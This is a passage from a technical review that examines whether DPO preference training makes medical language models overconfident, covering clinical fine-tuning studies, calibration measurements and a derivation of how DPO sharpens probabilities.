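Removing essential facts should have made the models much less certain, but it enlarged the sets only a little. Adding the option to abstain had a larger effect. Machcha and colleagues also had human annotators judge a sample of the questions with missing facts, and they considered abstention appropriate in 77.6% of cases. When a model abstained, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, but the models abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where the annotators thought they should.

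*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and on real clinical cases from a medical journal. On the real cases, with three wrong options left, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. Guessing would have given 25%. In the remaining cases, both models chose a wrong diagnosis or action.

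The wording of the option greatly affected how often models chose it. GPT-5.2 chose it about 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and about 20% when it read "I need assistance". When offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", the 17 models chose "I don't know" in only 5% of the real cases on average, and a wrong answer in 71%. An abstention rate therefore reflects a model's tendency to avoid certain phrases as well as its confidence.

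A model could also do well on such a test by abstaining every time, so the abstention rate means little without accuracy on answerable questions. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the "humility deficit", which is accuracy when the right answer is present minus the abstention rate when it is absent. The deficit generally grew with model size, because larger models improved more at finding the right answer than at rejecting wrong ones.

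Guo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure DPO was designed to simplify, arguing that this training rewards helpful-sounding compliance. They did not test any model before and after such training. They also recorded only the option each model chose, not its probability, so their test counts a wrong answer given at 30% confidence the same as one given at 99%.

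## Clinical tasks trained first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO

Three clinical studies, on common hospital text tasks, infertility treatment and intensive-care nursing notes, compare language models before and after DPO. None measured the models' confidence, so they can show whether DPO improves or worsens a model's answers, but not whether it reduces overconfidence.

### Four hospital tasks

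Savage and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. They trained two general models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four tasks each, with fewer than 5,000 examples per task, a number they consider realistic for a single hospital.

The classification task was to judge from a short case whether the patient might have a urinary tract infection. A positive answer required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and three physicians edited them. The triage task used real messages from patients to Stanford clinics, and the model had to classify each as urgent or not and choose whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The clinical reasoning task was to answer MedQA exam questions about diagnosis and treatment without seeing the answer options. The summarisation task was to condense a synthetic discharge note into two or three sentences.

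In classification and triage, the rejected answer was the label the physician had not chosen. In clinical reasoning, it was a random wrong option from the exam. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer and Llama2, an older and weaker model, wrote the rejected one. SFT had already used the same preferred answers, so the DPO stage added only the rejected ones.

Besides the three values of β, Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set the size of each update, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸. They used a development set to choose the best SFT and DPO models, then compared these with the original model on a separate test set. The clinical reasoning test set had 410 questions. Two physicians graded every answer, agreeing 97.2% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. Because the study made five comparisons, a difference counted as significant only if its P value was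 below 0.01.

The triage and classification scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

| Task | Model | Original | After SFT | After DPO | P value, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |
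| Triage: who should reply (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |
| Summarisation (1 to 5) | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <0.001 |
| Classification (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |

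The article reports Mistral's score after SFT for choosing who should reply as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. The table uses 0.58, which Savage, Ma and colleagues (2024) also reported in the preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine*. The score after DPO was higher than either figure.

On the exam questions, DPO added roughly 30 correct answers out of 410 for each model. It took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. A thousand steps of training on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO. The gain in summarisation is the least convincing, because GPT-4 graded the summaries and had also written the preferred ones. A model that learned to write more like GPT-4 could have scored higher without summarising better.

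Higher accuracy alone does not show less overconfidence. Llama3 answered 28% of the exam questions correctly after SFT and 36% after DPO. Suppose that its average confidence after SFT was 50%, which would make it overconfident by 22 points. That gap would shrink after DPO only if its average confidence rose by less than 8 points. If confidence rose to 65%, the gap would grow to 29 points. Savage and colleagues published the models, except those for triage, so other researchers could still measure the published models' confidence.

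### What an exam pair teaches

In an invented exam question, a 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain and a different blood pressure in each arm. The options are aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism, pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) and a strained chest muscle. The preferred answer is "aortic dissection", and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other three.

If pulmonary embolism is drawn, the pair contrasts two emergencies that a model could easily confuse, and the difference in blood pressure distinguishes them. If the strained muscle is drawn, the model probably already ranks the two answers correctly and has little to learn from the pair. The model's most likely error may not be among the options. Savage and colleagues removed the options from the questions, so a model could answer "heart attack", and no pair made from this question would correct that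 error.

Whichever option is drawn, the pair contains no hedged answer such as "probably a dissection, but a scan should confirm it". Both answers are equally confident, so the pair rewards only the right diagnosis, not a confident or doubtful tone. A model could train on all 4,095 pairs without encountering a question on which doubt was the better response. It may become right more often, but the pairs don't train it to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

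Other developers of medical models have built their preference pairs in similar ways. *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* describes DPO after SFT, with a chosen and a rejected diagnosis for each description of a patient's observable traits. *DxDirector* applies DPO to each step of a diagnosis, favouring steps that are correct and leave physicians the least work. Favouring less work for physicians could discourage a model from asking them for more information when it is unsure.

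### Changes in probability during training

The Hugging Face account where Savage and colleagues published their models also holds training logs. Several are for Llama3 runs on the exam questions, but they don't show which run produced the published scores. These runs started from the same SFT model, whose validation loss had levelled off at about 0.367, according to its log, *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_SFT*.

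The logs record the average log-probability of the right and wrong answers on evaluation questions, along with each answer's implied reward, which is β times the change in its log-probability since SFT. Dividing the reward by β shows how much DPO changed the log-probability of each kind of answer. The runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ are *MedQA_L3_300steps_1e6rate_01beta_CSFTDPO* (β = 0.1), *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO* (β = 0.3), and *MedQA L3 1000steps 1e6rate 05beta CSFTDPO* (β = 0.5). *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e5rate_01beta_CSFTDPO* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

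| β | Learning rate | Steps | Change in log-probability, right answers | Change in log-probability, wrong answers | Pairs in which the right answer gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 300 | +6.3 | −3.8 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | +9.6 | +0.1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | +10.2 | +1.8 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | −18.6 | −17.4 | 45% |

Training failed at the higher learning rate. The right and wrong answers both became far less probable, and the right answer became more probable relative to the wrong one in fewer than half of the pairs. The other three runs widened the average gap between right and wrong answers from 2.5 after SFT to between 10.9 and 12.6.

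Savage and colleagues describe DPO as raising the likelihood of desired responses and lowering that of rejected ones. With β at 0.3, however, the wrong answers did not become less probable on average. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. The wrong answers probably did not fall because right and wrong exam options have the same format, so an update that favours one also raises the probability of the other to some extent.

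The case for using DPO to reduce overconfidence depends on its lowering the probability of wrong answers. In the runs with β at 0.3 and 0.5, the wrong answers in the pairs did not become less probable on average. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the probability that the right answers gained came from text outside the pairs. Some of that text may have been the errors the model was most likely to make, but the logs don't cover them.

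The run with β at 0.5 shows a sign of overconfidence, though only about the ranking of the two answers. Its validation loss was lowest at step 400, at 0.490, and rose to 0.547 by step 1,000, while the share of correctly ranked pairs rose slightly, from 81% to 82%. The DPO loss is the log loss of the probability the model implies for the correct ranking. If the model had given each of its rankings a probability of 82%, its loss would have been 0.47. The actual loss was higher because the model gave very high probabilities to some wrong rankings. The run with β at 0.3 shows no such sign, since its final loss of 0.431 was below the 0.46 that a constant probability would have given.

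The implied probability measures change since SFT and grows with β, so it is not the confidence a doctor would see in a diagnosis. But the example shows that accuracy can hold steady or improve during DPO while a model becomes too sure of its errors, and a developer who selects models by accuracy alone would not notice this.

### The "deeper comprehension" explanation

To explain their scores, Savage and colleagues propose that the word associations learned in SFT are enough for simple tasks, while complex tasks need the "deeper comprehension" that DPO enables. Most of the pattern has simpler explanations.

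After SFT, both models had F1 scores of at least 0.97 on the infection cases, so DPO may have failed to help because there was almost no room for improvement, not because the task was simple. The triage results also only partly fit the explanation that DPO helps with tasks requiring abstract criteria. Judging urgency is such a task, but while DPO improved Llama3's score, Mistral's fell from 0.87 to 0.85.

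The preprint includes a fifth task, absent from the 2025 article, whose results are harder to reconcile with deeper comprehension. The models had to tell apart three causes of low blood sodium from three laboratory values. The cases were otherwise worded identically, so the models could not rely on wording. Both original models had an F1 score of 0.18. After SFT, Llama3 scored 0.18 and Mistral 0.16. After DPO, they scored 0.27 and 0.16, and neither difference from SFT was significant. If the score is an average over the three diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score 0.17. The original models had plenty of room to improve, but neither kind of training helped.

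Savage and colleagues also did not compare DPO with a further round of SFT using the same computing time. The flat validation loss in the SFT log suggests that more SFT would have gained little, so the rejected answers probably contributed something, but it is unclear whether they improved the model's comprehension. Researchers could test this by changing one decisive fact in a question, such as the difference in blood pressure, and checking whether the diagnosis changes with it.

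### Infertility treatment

DPO did much worse in a study of infertility care. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The base model was OpenBioLLM-8b, a medical model built on Llama 3. From a patient's history, test results and ultrasound report, the model had to write out its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the treatment method, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates them.

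Liu and colleagues used SFT to train the model on the decisions in the patients' charts, along with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then tried three ways of improving the SFT model. One was DPO, with β set to 0.3. Another was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each case and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score depended on how well four of the five decisions, all except the initial diagnosis, matched the chart. The last was in-context learning, which changes no weights. They added treatment guidelines to the prompt and told the model to use them only if it was unsure.

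In the study's preprint, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) report using the charted answer as the preferred response in each pair and the SFT model's own answer to the same case as the rejected one. This design targets errors the model actually makes. But in 300 of the 1,678 cases, the SFT model had already chosen the right treatment method and drug regimen, so the two answers differed only in their reasoning, wording or remaining decisions.

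The results below come from 821 patients whose records were not used in training. A partial match means the model named at least one of the charted diagnoses, and a full match means it named all of them.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% | 90.83% |
| Treatment method, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% | 74.76% |
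| Drug regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% | 59.44% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% | 75.01% |
| Initial diagnosis, partial match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% | 87.21% |
| Initial diagnosis, full match | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% | 16.09% |
| Mean error in starting dose (units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 | 48.38 |

Partial matches in initial diagnosis fell by more than half after DPO. The average accuracy leaves out this task, so it makes DPO look almost harmless. Liu and colleagues suggest in their preprint that DPO is vulnerable to noisy or ambiguous training signals. The way they built the preference pairs may explain the drop more specifically. The SFT model's diagnosis was at least partly right in 87% of test cases, so many of the rejected answers probably contained a correct diagnosis, and DPO may have made that diagnosis less probable along with the rest of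 the answer. They did not test either explanation.

Running DPO for more than one pass through the pairs made the model much less accurate. Accuracy on the treatment method fell from 75% after the first pass to 12% after the second, and to 9.4% in a run of up to ten passes. Recommending standard IVF to every patient would have scored 59%. Accuracy on the drug regimen fell from 60.9% to 38% and then to 18%. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the model from the first pass.

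Two specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without being told the source of each answer. They chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. One reviewer preferred SFT to GRPO in 77.5% of comparisons, the other in 54%. The specialists did not review the DPO model's answers, so their preference for SFT is not evidence against DPO.

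Building preference pairs from clinicians' judgements also carries a risk. The specialists gave the SFT model's treatment plans an average feasibility rating of 4.23 out of 5 when the gonadotropin dose matched the chart and 4.19 when it did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the coherence of the whole plan, not whether each decision was right. A model trained with DPO on preferences like these could learn to write convincing plans without learning to choose better doses.

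Liu and colleagues say they did not measure calibration within patient subgroups or confidence in the overlapping treatment categories. They mention that optimising too hard for a reward is known to amplify "confidently stated yet weakly justified outputs", but their data cannot show whether GRPO or DPO did so. The in-context learning test did require the model to estimate its own uncertainty, since it was supposed to consult the guidelines only when unsure. The model's accuracy on the drug regimen fell by about 4 points, which could mean that it estimated its uncertainty badly or that the guidelines did not help.

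### Heart-failure nursing notes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* to train Mistral-7B to rewrite informal intensive-care notes about heart-failure patients in a clear, professional format. They built 21,210 preference pairs by ranking GPT's rewrites, which experts had checked, above Mistral's own, and both above the original notes. They describe no SFT stage before DPO, so the study does not isolate what DPO adds to SFT.

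Clinical experts rated a sample of 100 notes from each model. DPO raised the average score for accuracy from 65.2 to 79.6 out of 100, and for completeness from 62.8 to 77.3. Fan and colleagues also report that perplexity, which they use to measure fluency, fell from 15.3 to 14.0. Lower perplexity means that a language model assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare token probabilities with whether the note is right.

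One of their examples shows how a fluent note can still be wrong. The original note records that staff lowered a ventilated patient's oxygen concentration to 50% and the inspiratory pressure to 22, without giving the starting values. The DPO model wrote that oxygen had gone from 60% to 50% and inspiratory pressure from 12 to 7.5. It invented both starting values, and 7.5 was the figure for a different ventilator setting. Before DPO, Mistral also mislabelled settings, but it did not invent any starting values. Fan and colleagues found that such errors became less frequent overall after DPO, but those that remained looked like any other entry, so the next nurse would have no warning to check them.

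## A controlled comparison of confidence after SFT and after DPO

None of the three clinical studies measured confidence before and after DPO, so the best controlled evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with SFT, with DPO and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the infertility study. They applied each method separately to the original model, so the comparison shows how each one changes confidence, but not what DPO does to a model that has just been through SFT.

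### Tasks, confidence score and preference pairs

In four of the seven tasks, the model gives a label. It answers yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), sorts news articles by topic (AG News), answers multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and picks the best continuation of a text (HellaSwag). In the other three, it writes free-text answers to school maths problems (GSM8K) and to trivia questions with and without supporting documents (TriviaQA).

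On the label tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} c(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $c$ is the product of a label's token probabilities and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of valid labels. If a model assigns 0.60 to one label, 0.20 to the only other label and 0.20 to text that is not a label, its confidence in the first label is 0.75. On the free-text tasks, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

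The preferred answers in the DPO pairs were the ones used for SFT. For the label tasks and the yes-or-no self-assessments, the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong label. For maths and trivia answers, it was an empty string. Pairs with an empty string reward answering over not answering and contain no plausible wrong answer, so DPO had little chance to correct the model's real errors in its maths and trivia answers.

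Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, half the smallest value that Savage and colleagues tried. They ran every method for 1,600 steps, but the amount of training still differed because each SFT step used 32 examples while each DPO step used 16 pairs, and the learning rate for DPO was half that for SFT.

For maths and trivia, the SFT model also trained on correct answers that it had written itself, an advantage that medical SFT often lacks. Training on its own solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. Medical developers commonly train on answers from clinicians or a stronger model, so they may not get equally good results.

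### Calibration improved after DPO, but far less than after SFT

The first three columns below are averages over the seven tasks. The last column is mean confidence minus accuracy, calculated here from the confidence and accuracy that Xie and colleagues list for each tenth of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | +14.3 points |
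| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | −0.8 points |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | +7.5 points |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | +7.6 points |

DPO roughly halved the model's average overconfidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and they are right about the four label tasks, where accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. Mean confidence on those tasks rose by at most 1.5 points because it was already 98% or 99%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained with GRPO, which may be why it was so confident. A medical model with a mean confidence of 80% after SFT has much more room for confidence to rise, so the same gain in accuracy might not reduce its overconfidence.

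Calibration on trivia improved even though accuracy fell slightly, so accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. Without documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3%. With documents, ECE fell from 0.158 to 0.123. These two tasks account for more than a third of the total drop in ECE. The self-assessment pairs are a more likely cause, because in some of them "No" was the preferred response because the answer was wrong. On trivia without documents, these pairs may have helped lower mean confidence from 72% to 53%, almost exactly the model's accuracy.

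But most of the individual confidences behind that average were close to 0 or 1. After DPO, the least confident 40% of those trivia answers had confidences that rounded to 0.000, although about one in five was right. The most confident half had a confidence of 1.000, although about one in six was wrong. This underconfidence and overconfidence cancel in the average, but both add to ECE.

AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785, almost entirely because of the maths problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Its average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81, with a loss on BoolQ offset by a gain on HellaSwag. The maths figure after DPO is based on only about 80 wrong answers, and Xie and colleagues report a single run of each method. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence that DPO generally makes confidence less useful for identifying errors.

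On BoolQ, the least confident tenth of the model's answers was right 58.1% of the time after either SFT or DPO, but the model's mean confidence in those answers was 0.607 after SFT and 0.969 after DPO. A user who saw only the confidence would know to check these answers after SFT but not after DPO.

Such extreme confidence also makes a threshold hard to use. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, the starting model and the SFT model looked up documents for a trivia question only when their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5% for the SFT model, but only from 25.0% to 30.6% for the starting model. To have doctors review the least certain fifth or half of a model's diagnoses, a hospital would need confidence scores that vary like the SFT model's.

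*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) supports the SFT result. SFT cut ECE to about 7% on CommonsenseQA and 4% on a content-moderation task, whereas most confidences stayed close to 1 after GRPO. The paper did not test DPO. SFT does not always help this much, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence measures on six models and three datasets. It found large differences in calibration before and after SFT, and calibration was sometimes poor afterwards. The measures' ability to rank answers by quality could also drop sharply from one training epoch to the next.

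### Why DPO sharpens probabilities

Xie and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each loss fits. SFT fits how often each answer appears in the data, while DPO fits how often one answer is preferred to another. DPO expresses these preference frequencies as changes from the reference model and does not fix the absolute probabilities.

The effect on confidence follows from the DPO loss. The derivation below is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. Suppose that a large group of patients have indistinguishable notes, 70% of them have disease A and 30% have disease B. An SFT model that has learned the frequencies assigns A a probability of 0.70. DPO then starts from that model, with each patient's true disease as the preferred answer and the other disease as the rejected one. A wins 70% of the pairs and B wins 30%. If $m = \log \rho(A) - \log \rho(B)$ is the difference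 between the two log-ratios, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.7 \log \sigma(\beta m) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta m) - 0.7]$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.7$. At that point βm is the logarithm of 7/3, so $m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{7}{3}$. Since $m$ measures the change from the SFT model, whose odds for A were already 7 to 3, the final odds are

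$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{7}{3} \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

| Training | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Share of patients with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.3 to 1 | 0.700 | 70% |
| Full DPO, β = 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.845 | 70% |
| Full DPO, β = 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.927 | 70% |
| Full DPO, β = 0.3 | 39 to 1 | 0.975 | 70% |
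| Full DPO, β = 0.1 | 11,000 to 1 | 0.9999 | 70% |

The model's most probable diagnosis for each of these patients is A both before and after DPO, so accuracy stays at 70% while confidence rises by up to 30 points. This happens without any mistakes in the pairs or failures in training. The SFT model already reflected the 70:30 split, and DPO multiplies the odds by that ratio another $1/\beta$ times, so at β = 0.1 the model in effect counts the same evidence 11 times.

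At the optimum, the preference probability implied by the loss, $\sigma(\beta m)$, is 0.70. The model is therefore calibrated about which disease is preferred in a pair, but badly overconfident about which disease the patient has. The optimum fixes only the odds between A and B, so if other diagnoses are possible, their total probability could rise or fall without changing this loss.

The DPO loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, so Xie and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that DPO needs to push the model towards overconfidence in preferred outputs. Overconfidence is expected when the answers in the pairs take up most of the probability, as diagnoses A and B do here.

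The derivation agrees with an analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has the same ideal solution as DPO. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the trained model's probabilities match the preferences when β is 1 and the reference model favours neither answer. An SFT model that has learned anything about the disease will favour one. They also find that at β = 0.1, an answer preferred more than 70% of the time ends up with a probability above 0.99. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Later work, including *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), has tried to repair it.

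### Unanimous pairs and the length of training

If every patient in the group had disease A, every pair would favour A and the average loss would be $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so no finite $m$ minimises it, and the probability of B would approach zero for any β. Azar and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2023. *SLIME* (2026) summarises their result as showing that, when preferences are deterministic, the implied reward tends to infinity and the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also reports their point that DPO can converge to a model that always gives the same answer.

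Medical preference pairs for the same case often all favour the same answer. An exam question has one correct option, so every pair made from it has the same preferred answer, and a patient's record usually has one final diagnosis. In the 70:30 example, the patients who had B limited the model's confidence in A only because the model could not tell the patients apart. If it learns to recognise each training patient, all the pairs for that patient favour the same diagnosis and the limit disappears.

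Training usually stops long before these extremes. DPO starts at $m = 0$, and with β at 0.1, the optimum in the 70:30 example is $m = 8.5$. If training stops at $m = 0.5$, the probability of A is 0.79, compared with 0.86 at $m = 1$ and 0.95 at $m = 2$. Training for few steps at a low learning rate therefore leaves the model closer to its SFT probabilities than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about stopping early, but add that it can't remove the bias entirely because the training target is itself biased.

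Even a short run at a small learning rate can greatly change the relative probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers. In the logs from Savage and colleagues' exam runs, 300 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶ widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers by about 10. Those figures are for whole written answers and randomly chosen wrong options, so they don't translate directly into confidence in a diagnosis.

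### DPO applied to an SFT model

Because Xie and colleagues started DPO from a model that was already close to certain, their results can't show how much DPO sharpens predictions after SFT. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested models from successive stages of training on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The main comparison used Mistral-7B, an SFT version of it made by other developers, and Zephyr, which those developers made by training the SFT version with DPO. They trained Zephyr for one pass over 60,000 preference pairs from a general dataset, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

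Liu calculated token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. The average was 1.175 for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO reduced it more than twice as much as SFT did. This fits the derivation, even though training used a low learning rate and a single pass over the data.

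The effect on repeated sampling was smaller. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with similar wording. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5% (three questions) after SFT to 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, so Liu's conclusion that DPO, not SFT, causes the loss of variety is too strong.

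A second chain of models, Tulu 3, showed almost no such loss. The average number of groups rose from 9.02 after SFT to 9.31 after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers used a more varied set of pairs, and the extra stage may also have changed the result. Sharpening therefore depends on the data and the rest of the training as well as on the DPO loss. Liu also did not compare confidence with accuracy at each stage, so although the drop in entropy shows that Zephyr became more certain, it does not show whether Zephyr became overconfident.

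In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested how well uncertainty scores separate good outputs from bad ones in Llama3-8B, comparing an SFT version with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and by repeated rounds of DPO. The separation improved in fewer cases with DPO than with reinforcement learning, and the results varied by task. They take this as a sign of overconfidence, but their measure, like AUROC, depends only on ranking, so it can't show whether confidence is too high.

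Their proposed cause, the "squeezing effect", is nevertheless useful. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described it in 2025. When training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the answer the model already favoured. Suppose that a model assigns 0.60 to pulmonary embolism, 0.30 to aortic dissection, 0.05 to pericarditis and 0.05 to everything else. One large gradient step whose only objective is to lower the log-probability of pericarditis reduces its probability to 0.01, raises embolism to 0.70 and lowers dissection to 0.26. If the patient has a dissection, the step was right to lower pericarditis, but it also made the model more confident in embolism, which is wrong.

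When the two answers in a pair are single labels, the push on the preferred label cancels this side effect. The push may not cancel it in longer answers, because once the wording diverges, the model predicts each answer's later tokens from different preceding text. The risk is greatest when the rejected answer is one the model would seldom give, such as a random wrong exam option.

### Errors that a model no longer flags

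Overconfidence can also appear in a model's judgement of its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems, then check each answer and give a verdict of pass or fail. They trained two versions with DPO, each for one epoch with β = 0.1. The "forward" version learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions written by the original model, and the "backward" version learned from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts.

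| | Original model | Forward DPO | Backward DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers flagged as wrong | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Right answers flagged as wrong | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

The original model flagged 67.8% of its own errors (40 of 59). It flagged about 45% after either forward DPO (21 of 47) or backward DPO (19 of 41). With so few errors, the size of the drop is very uncertain. For forward DPO, the data are compatible with a drop of about 5 to 42 percentage points.

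Forward DPO made the model more accurate, but the number of wrong answers it passed as correct rose from 19 to 26. The share of wrong answers it flagged fell, and DPO eliminating the errors that were easiest to notice could explain only part of that drop. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 of the eliminated errors, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47 (60%), whereas the DPO model flagged 21 (45%).

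After backward DPO, the model issued fewer fail verdicts of every kind, and 68% of those it issued were right, compared with 51% for the original model. It seems to have become more reluctant to fail an answer without becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After forward DPO, only 40% of fail verdicts were right, which suggests that the model's judgement had deteriorated. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that training on answers marked as correct may raise a model's confidence beyond the training examples, including where it should be unsure.

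Forward DPO is the closer match to the medical studies because its pairs also contrast right answers with wrong ones. Its rejected answers were also the original model's own errors, not random exam options. Even so, a clinic that relied on such a model to check its own diagnoses could receive fewer wrong answers overall but more that come without a warning.

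## Confidence on medical exam questions after DPO

Two studies used medical exam questions to test models before and after DPO. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) followed a medical model from SFT to DPO and reported how far apart its right and wrong answers moved, but not its calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration on medical questions, but in general models.

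### MedLLM

MedLLM has about 100 million parameters, compared with 4 billion for the smaller MedGemma. Rahman and colleagues trained it on general web text and then on web text selected for its similarity to medical questions and answers. They used SFT to train a separate model for each benchmark to predict the label of the right option. Each SFT model was both the starting point and the reference model for a DPO run with β = 0.1.

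The preference pairs ranked the right answer above each wrong option in turn, so a four-option question gave three pairs. These pairs always included the wrong option that the model favoured, which Savage and colleagues' random draw could miss.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 26.6% | 28.1% |
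| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,862 | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) | 500 | 57.9% | 58.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three benchmarks. The gain on MedMCQA is about 42 more right answers. It is uncertain because accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three runs, and Rahman and colleagues tested significance only against other developers' models. The largest gain is on MMLU, for which they reused the MedMCQA model, but they describe the MMLU result as a slight regression, which contradicts their table.

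The probabilities changed much more than the accuracy. The mean difference between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, which Rahman and colleagues call the margin, grew from 0.1037 to 0.5403, or 5.2 times its original value.

A margin of $m$ corresponds to odds of $e^m$, so the typical odds of the right answer against a wrong one rose from 1.11:1 to 1.72:1. If the three wrong options of a question were equally probable, the right option's probability would have risen from 27% to 36%, which is still very low confidence.

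These odds may be too low, because Rahman and colleagues don't say whether they divided the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, or which benchmark the margin comes from. Their validation loss on MedMCQA gives a partial check. It was 0.6611 at the end of DPO, and the DPO loss can be that low only if the average log-ratio difference between right and wrong answers is at least 0.65:

$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 0.65) = 0.661$$

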